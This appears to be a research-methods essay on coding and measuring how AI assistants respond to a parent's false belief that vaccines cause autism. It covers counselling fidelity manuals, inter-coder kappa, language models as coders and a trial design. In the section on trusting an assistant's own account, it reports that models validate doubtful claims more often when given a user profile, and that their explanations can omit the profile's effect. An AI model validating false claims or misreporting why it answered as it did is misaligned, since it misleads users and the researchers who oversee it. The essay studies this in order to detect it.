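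Strategy fidelity is how closely a reply follows the approach the developer or researcher intended. Without measuring it, researchers can't tell whether the assistants in a trial used different approaches or were only given different prompts. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* cites a review of 15 studies in which language models used motivational interviewing. Only six of the studies checked fidelity.

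### Questions that the text can answer

A coder is a person or model that labels replies. Coders should be able to work from the conversation alone, without guessing what the assistant intended. These questions are enough to separate contradiction, refutation, redirection and accommodation:

| Question | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Does the assistant state that the claim is false? | Yes, only by implication, or no |
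| Does it give evidence against the claim? | The number of separate facts |
| Does it answer as if the claim were true? | Yes, in part, or no |
| Does it offer another reference point? | None, or the kind (explanation, benefit, value, experience or question) |
| How much text goes to each? | The number of words |
| Does the approach change in later replies? | Where it changes, and what the user had just written |

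Suppose an assistant sends the user with the letter this reply, which mixes several approaches:

| Sentence | Words | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "It must have been frightening to watch your nephew lose his words." | 12 | Empathy |
| "Vaccines don't cause autism." | 4 | States that the claim is false |
| "A WHO committee reviewed 31 studies and found no causal link." | 11 | Evidence against the claim |
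| "Two doses of the vaccine prevent nearly all cases of measles, so your daughter would be well protected if it reached her school." | 23 | Another reference point (benefit) |
| "Would you like help writing some questions for her doctor?" | 10 | Another reference point (question) |

The last two sentences make up 33 of the 60 words. The reply is still a refutation, however much it contains about other things, because it states that the claim is false and gives evidence. The coder should also record that the new reference points are a benefit and a question. Neither explains why the boy stopped talking, so the refutation leaves that unexplained.

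The word counts matter because a user may skim past a four-word denial. Labeling this reply only as "refutation" would make it look the same as one that used all 60 words to discuss the evidence about autism.

Suppose the user then answers, "I was there. I saw it happen." The assistant replies, "I won't argue with what you saw. Let's concentrate on protecting your daughter from measles." This second reply redirects, and the user could take its first sentence as a concession. A researcher who classified the conversation by only the opening refutation or only the later redirection would miss that the assistant stopped contradicting the claim when the user objected.

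Some tests can't detect whether an assistant changes its approach after an objection. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, each model wrote one reply at a time to a conversation between a human therapist and a client, and never saw its own earlier replies. This kept the conversations coherent but meant no model had to maintain its approach after a client objected to it.

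Coders need a written rule for implied denials, such as "autism begins before birth". They could mark such sentences as implied, and the researchers could then analyse the results twice, once counting the sentences as denials and once not. The researchers could also ask users afterwards, "Does the assistant think the vaccine caused the autism?" If most users who read the sentence answer no, it works as a denial in practice.

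### What the counselling manuals measure

Researchers who study motivational interviewing have coded conversations for decades. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) describes their most widely used instrument, known as the MITI. A coder usually listens to a random 20-minute segment of a session. The coder scores the counsellor from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership, encouraging change talk and softening sustain talk, and counts ten kinds of behaviour, such as questions and reflections.

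Four of the ten concern information and disagreement. "Giving information" covers neutral facts. "Persuade" covers open attempts to change a client's opinion or behaviour with facts, logic or advice. "Persuade with permission" covers the same attempts when the counsellor has asked first or stressed that the choice is the client's. "Confront" covers "directly and unambiguously disagreeing", as well as correcting, shaming and warning.

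These codes don't separate refutation from redirection. Under the manual's definitions, a coder would probably label an assistant's sentences like this:

| Sentence | Likely MITI code | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| "Studies have found no link between vaccines and autism." | Giving information | Refutation |
| "Studies have found no link, so you should stop blaming the vaccine." | Persuade | Refutation |
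| "You're wrong about the vaccine." | Confront | Bare contradiction |
| "Two doses prevent nearly all measles." | Giving information | Redirection |
| "Two doses prevent nearly all measles, so you should let her have them." | Persuade | Redirection |

The MITI mostly measures how hard a counsellor pushes, whereas refuting and redirecting differ in which claim the assistant gives facts about. Coders also apply each code at most once per turn, so one sentence of persuasion counts the same as ten sentences.

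A high MITI score can even be a sign that the counsellor left a false claim alone. Moyers and colleagues list occasionally correcting or refuting a client among the examples of a partnership score of 2. Counsellors score high on softening sustain talk when they don't linger on the client's reasons against changing, and the nephew is this user's main reason. Comparing refutation with redirection by MITI score would therefore be biased towards redirection.

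Moyers and colleagues also warn that the MITI is of limited value when the goal isn't a behaviour. Vaccinating the daughter would count as a behaviour, but giving up the belief about autism would not. The manual's thresholds for fair and good practice, such as two reflections for every question, rest on expert opinion. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of motivational interviewing in veterinary practice, still describes them that way.

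The MITI is a shorter version of the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, or MISC. In *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, coders go through each session three times, once to rate it as a whole, once to divide it into single thoughts and once to label each thought. The coders label what both people say, in order, with 17 codes for the counsellor. The MITI leaves out client change talk, according to CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*.

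The MISC preserves the order of events, so researchers can use it to see whether a counsellor changes approach after a client objects. However, it has no separate code for a polite factual correction. "Confront" includes disagreeing and correcting, but it also implies disapproval, and Houck and colleagues tell coders not to use it when in doubt. One coder could label a gentle "the vaccine didn't cause it" as "giving information" while another labels it "confront".

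### Rating an AI's strategies round by round

In the 2024 conspiracy trial, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the conversations it had held with participants. They gave it definitions of 11 strategies and asked how much the AI had used each one in each of the three rounds:

- **None:** not used.
- **Low:** used rarely, in a limited fashion.
- **Moderate:** used repeatedly or with clear emphasis.
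- **High:** used extensively or centrally.

In 83 percent of conversations, GPT-4 Turbo judged that the AI had made extensive use of alternative explanations based on evidence. It rated encouragement of critical thinking as moderate or high in 99 percent. In most conversations it rated building rapport and finding common ground as only moderate. (These figures come from the original article, before the correction. The data released in September 2026 include Costello and colleagues' counts of the ratings by strategy and round.)

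Some features of this scheme are useful for studying replies to false beliefs. It codes "alternative explanations" separately from "conflicting evidence", so a researcher could tell whether an assistant offered another explanation to replace the false one. It also rates each round separately, which can reveal a change of approach. However, it has no strategy for plain denial or for bypassing, which offers facts about something else, so a reply about protection from measles would have no obvious place.

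The ratings may also be less independent than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo proposed the strategies, carried out the conversations and then judged them. The rating prompt labeled the speakers "Debunker" and "Believer" and described the debunker's role as convincing the believer, which could lead a rater to find refutation in an ambiguous reply. Costello and colleagues examined a small sample and found no obvious mistakes, but they did not compare the ratings with those of trained people and warn that the results "may lack validity".

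### Measuring agreement between coders

If two coders label the same replies and often disagree, the labels can't be a reliable measure of the approach. The simplest statistic is the percentage of replies on which they agree, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each decide that the assistant contradicted the claim in half of the replies. If they were guessing, they would both answer yes 25 percent of the time and both answer no 25 percent of the time, so chance agreement is 50 percent. If they actually agree on 85 percent of replies, then

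κ = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

The same 85 percent agreement can be little better than chance when one answer is rare. If both coders find contradiction in only 10 percent of replies, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, and kappa falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.17. Researchers should therefore report kappa for each code as well as overall. Studies with only one coder can't report kappa. For example, one expert coded the transcripts in *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, an 18-participant study that compared an AI coach, a novice human coach and a scripted chatbot.

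### How well language models apply the codes

Coding by hand takes trained people a long time. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) describes attempts to automate it, from early programs that looked for linguistic features to language models that apply the MISC.

In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026) compared how GPT-4.1 and two certified practitioners coded the same 72 messages. The messages came from two practice sessions in Spanish, in which facilitators talked to a chatbot playing an adolescent. GPT-4.1 had definitions from the coding manuals but no special training.

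| Code | κ between the two people | κ between GPT-4.1 and each person |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.79 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as a second person at recognising information, affirmations and open questions. It missed every complex reflection, in which a counsellor puts into words something the client has only hinted at. The two people each found three or four of these, and they often disagreed with each other about reflections. With so few examples the figures are very imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their agreement on simple reflections runs from −0.20 to 0.70.

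Confrontation, the code closest to contradiction, was almost absent. One person applied it to a single message, and the other never used it. They agreed on 71 of 72 messages, or 98.6 percent, but chance agreement was also 98.6 percent, so kappa was zero. The study can't show how well GPT-4.1 would notice that an assistant had told a user a claim was false.

A model should easily recognise a plain denial such as "vaccines don't cause autism", because its wording is explicit, as it is for questions and information. Implied denials will probably be harder to recognise, as implied content was for the graders in Mahmoud and colleagues' work on rubrics. Before relying on a model as a coder, researchers should test it on many replies with plain denials, many with implied denials and many with none.

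Cardozo and colleagues recommend that a model do the first round of coding and flag difficult cases for people to judge. People should also check a random sample of the unflagged cases, because GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have flagged the complex reflections it missed.

### What changes in belief and attitude can add

Users' answers after the conversation are another kind of evidence. If a user's attitude to the vaccine improves but their belief that it causes autism stays the same, the assistant may have bypassed the claim. However, an unconvincing refutation from a likeable assistant could have the same effect. The user might also have changed their mind about autism without wanting to admit it, or the question might have been too crude to detect a small change.

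Suppose this pattern follows 60 percent of redirecting conversations and 30 percent of refuting ones (the figures are invented). If an assistant uses the two approaches equally often, the chance that it redirected a user who shows the pattern is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or about 67 percent. Coding the conversation itself would identify the approach far more reliably.

A fall in belief suggests refutation but doesn't prove it, since the article about bees and genetically modified crops lowered belief in the allergy claim without mentioning it.

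Outcomes are more useful for learning which parts of a reply matter. In an early version of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues related the AI's strategies to the change in belief and found that only reasoning-based tactics explained a significant part of it. That analysis is weaker evidence than their comparison of randomly assigned instructions, because the AI may reason more with people who offer more reasons of their own, and those people may be easier to persuade.

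### Whether to trust the assistant's own account

Anyone can see whether an assistant contradicted the claim by reading its reply, so researchers don't need to ask it that. If they do ask which approach it took, they can treat its answer as one more coder's opinion and measure agreement by calculating kappa between that answer and the labels of people who haven't seen it.

An assistant's description of what it plans to do is even less useful. Before rating the 2024 conversations, Costello and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo ten times which strategies it would use to talk somebody out of a conspiracy theory. The lists were similar but not identical, and the researchers kept the strategies that appeared in at least half of them. In the real conversations, the AI relied heavily on alternative explanations and used several of the other listed strategies much less, such as addressing the person's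 psychological needs. Somebody who had read only the lists would have expected a more even mixture. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4 Turbo was answering a hypothetical question and also supplied the ratings.

An assistant's account of why it chose an approach is harder to check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short profile of the user makes models validate doubtful claims more often. Researchers could use this finding to test an assistant's account by sending the same message with and without the profile and asking the assistant to explain each reply. If it refutes the claim only when the profile is missing, but attributes the other reply to a wish to be kind, its explanation has left out the profile's effect. A fluent explanation is not evidence of accuracy, since a model can write equally plausible reasons for someone else's replies, as one did in a study by Yang and colleagues.

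### A fair trial of refutation against redirection

A trial could randomly assign parents who blame the MMR vaccine for autism to refutation, bypassing, both or an unrelated chat. The refuting AI should explain the evidence and the timing of the symptoms, because comparing bypassing with a bare "that's false" would make bypassing look better than it is.

The conversations should otherwise be as alike as possible. By default, models write replies of very different lengths. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, the median reply to real clients was 27 words for one model and about 45 for two others, compared with seven for the human therapist. In the trial, each AI could write about 120 words per reply, open with the same kind of sympathetic sentence and include four facts: four about autism, four about protection from measles, or two of each. The combined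 group would then get only half as many facts of each kind, but giving it all eight would make it impossible to separate the effect of combining the approaches from the effect of saying more.

The researchers also need a rule for when a parent asks the bypassing AI directly whether vaccines cause autism. The AI should answer honestly, even though that means contradicting the claim. If it avoided the question, the study would be testing evasion rather than bypassing.

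Before the trial, the researchers should try out the AI's instructions and revise them until coders find the intended approach in nearly all replies. During the trial, they could code a random sample. *Feasibility pilot of a novel coaching intervention to optimize cannabis use* coded a random 20 percent of sessions and counted 80 percent adherence to the planned content as a pass. Coders shouldn't know which instructions the AI had or how the parent's views changed, since a coder who expects a refutation may read one into "autism begins before birth". The researchers could follow *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, which put human and AI counselling sessions into the same format, shuffled them and did not tell the raters which were which.

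The main analysis should keep every parent in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if their conversation fails the check. An AI may abandon refutation mainly when parents argue back, so dropping those conversations would leave the refuting group with the more agreeable parents.

Poor fidelity then makes a real difference harder to find. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

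n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where *d* is the standardised difference between two groups, 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For *d* = 0.1, or 2.5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the answer is about 1,570 people per group. The four groups would need about 6,280 parents. If 20 percent of the parents in each of two groups actually got the other group's approach, the difference between those groups would shrink from 0.1 to 0.06, and detecting it would take about 4,360 people per group.

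The trial should measure belief, attitude and behaviour separately. With 1,570 parents per group, the researchers could detect a difference of about five percentage points in vaccination rates, such as 50 percent in one group and 55 percent in the other.

The order of the questions matters too, because a question about autism brings the false claim back to mind and could undo part of the effect of bypassing. The researchers could ask about attitude first, or vary the order at random to see whether it changes the results. They should ask the same questions again after a few weeks and after several months, and recruit extra parents to allow for those who don't return. If 15 percent dropped out, each group would need about 1,850 parents at the start.

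Following parents for months creates an ethical problem. Correcting everyone at the end of the session, as Calabrese and Albarracín did, leaves nobody misinformed but makes it impossible to measure lasting effects on belief. In this trial, waiting to correct the bypassing group would leave some parents believing that a safe vaccine causes autism while they decide whether their child should have it. The researchers could correct the claim for everyone shortly before the child's appointment, but then they couldn't measure how bypassing alone affects vaccination. They could instead study long-term effects with a less risky false belief, such as one about money or food, but the results might not apply to vaccines.
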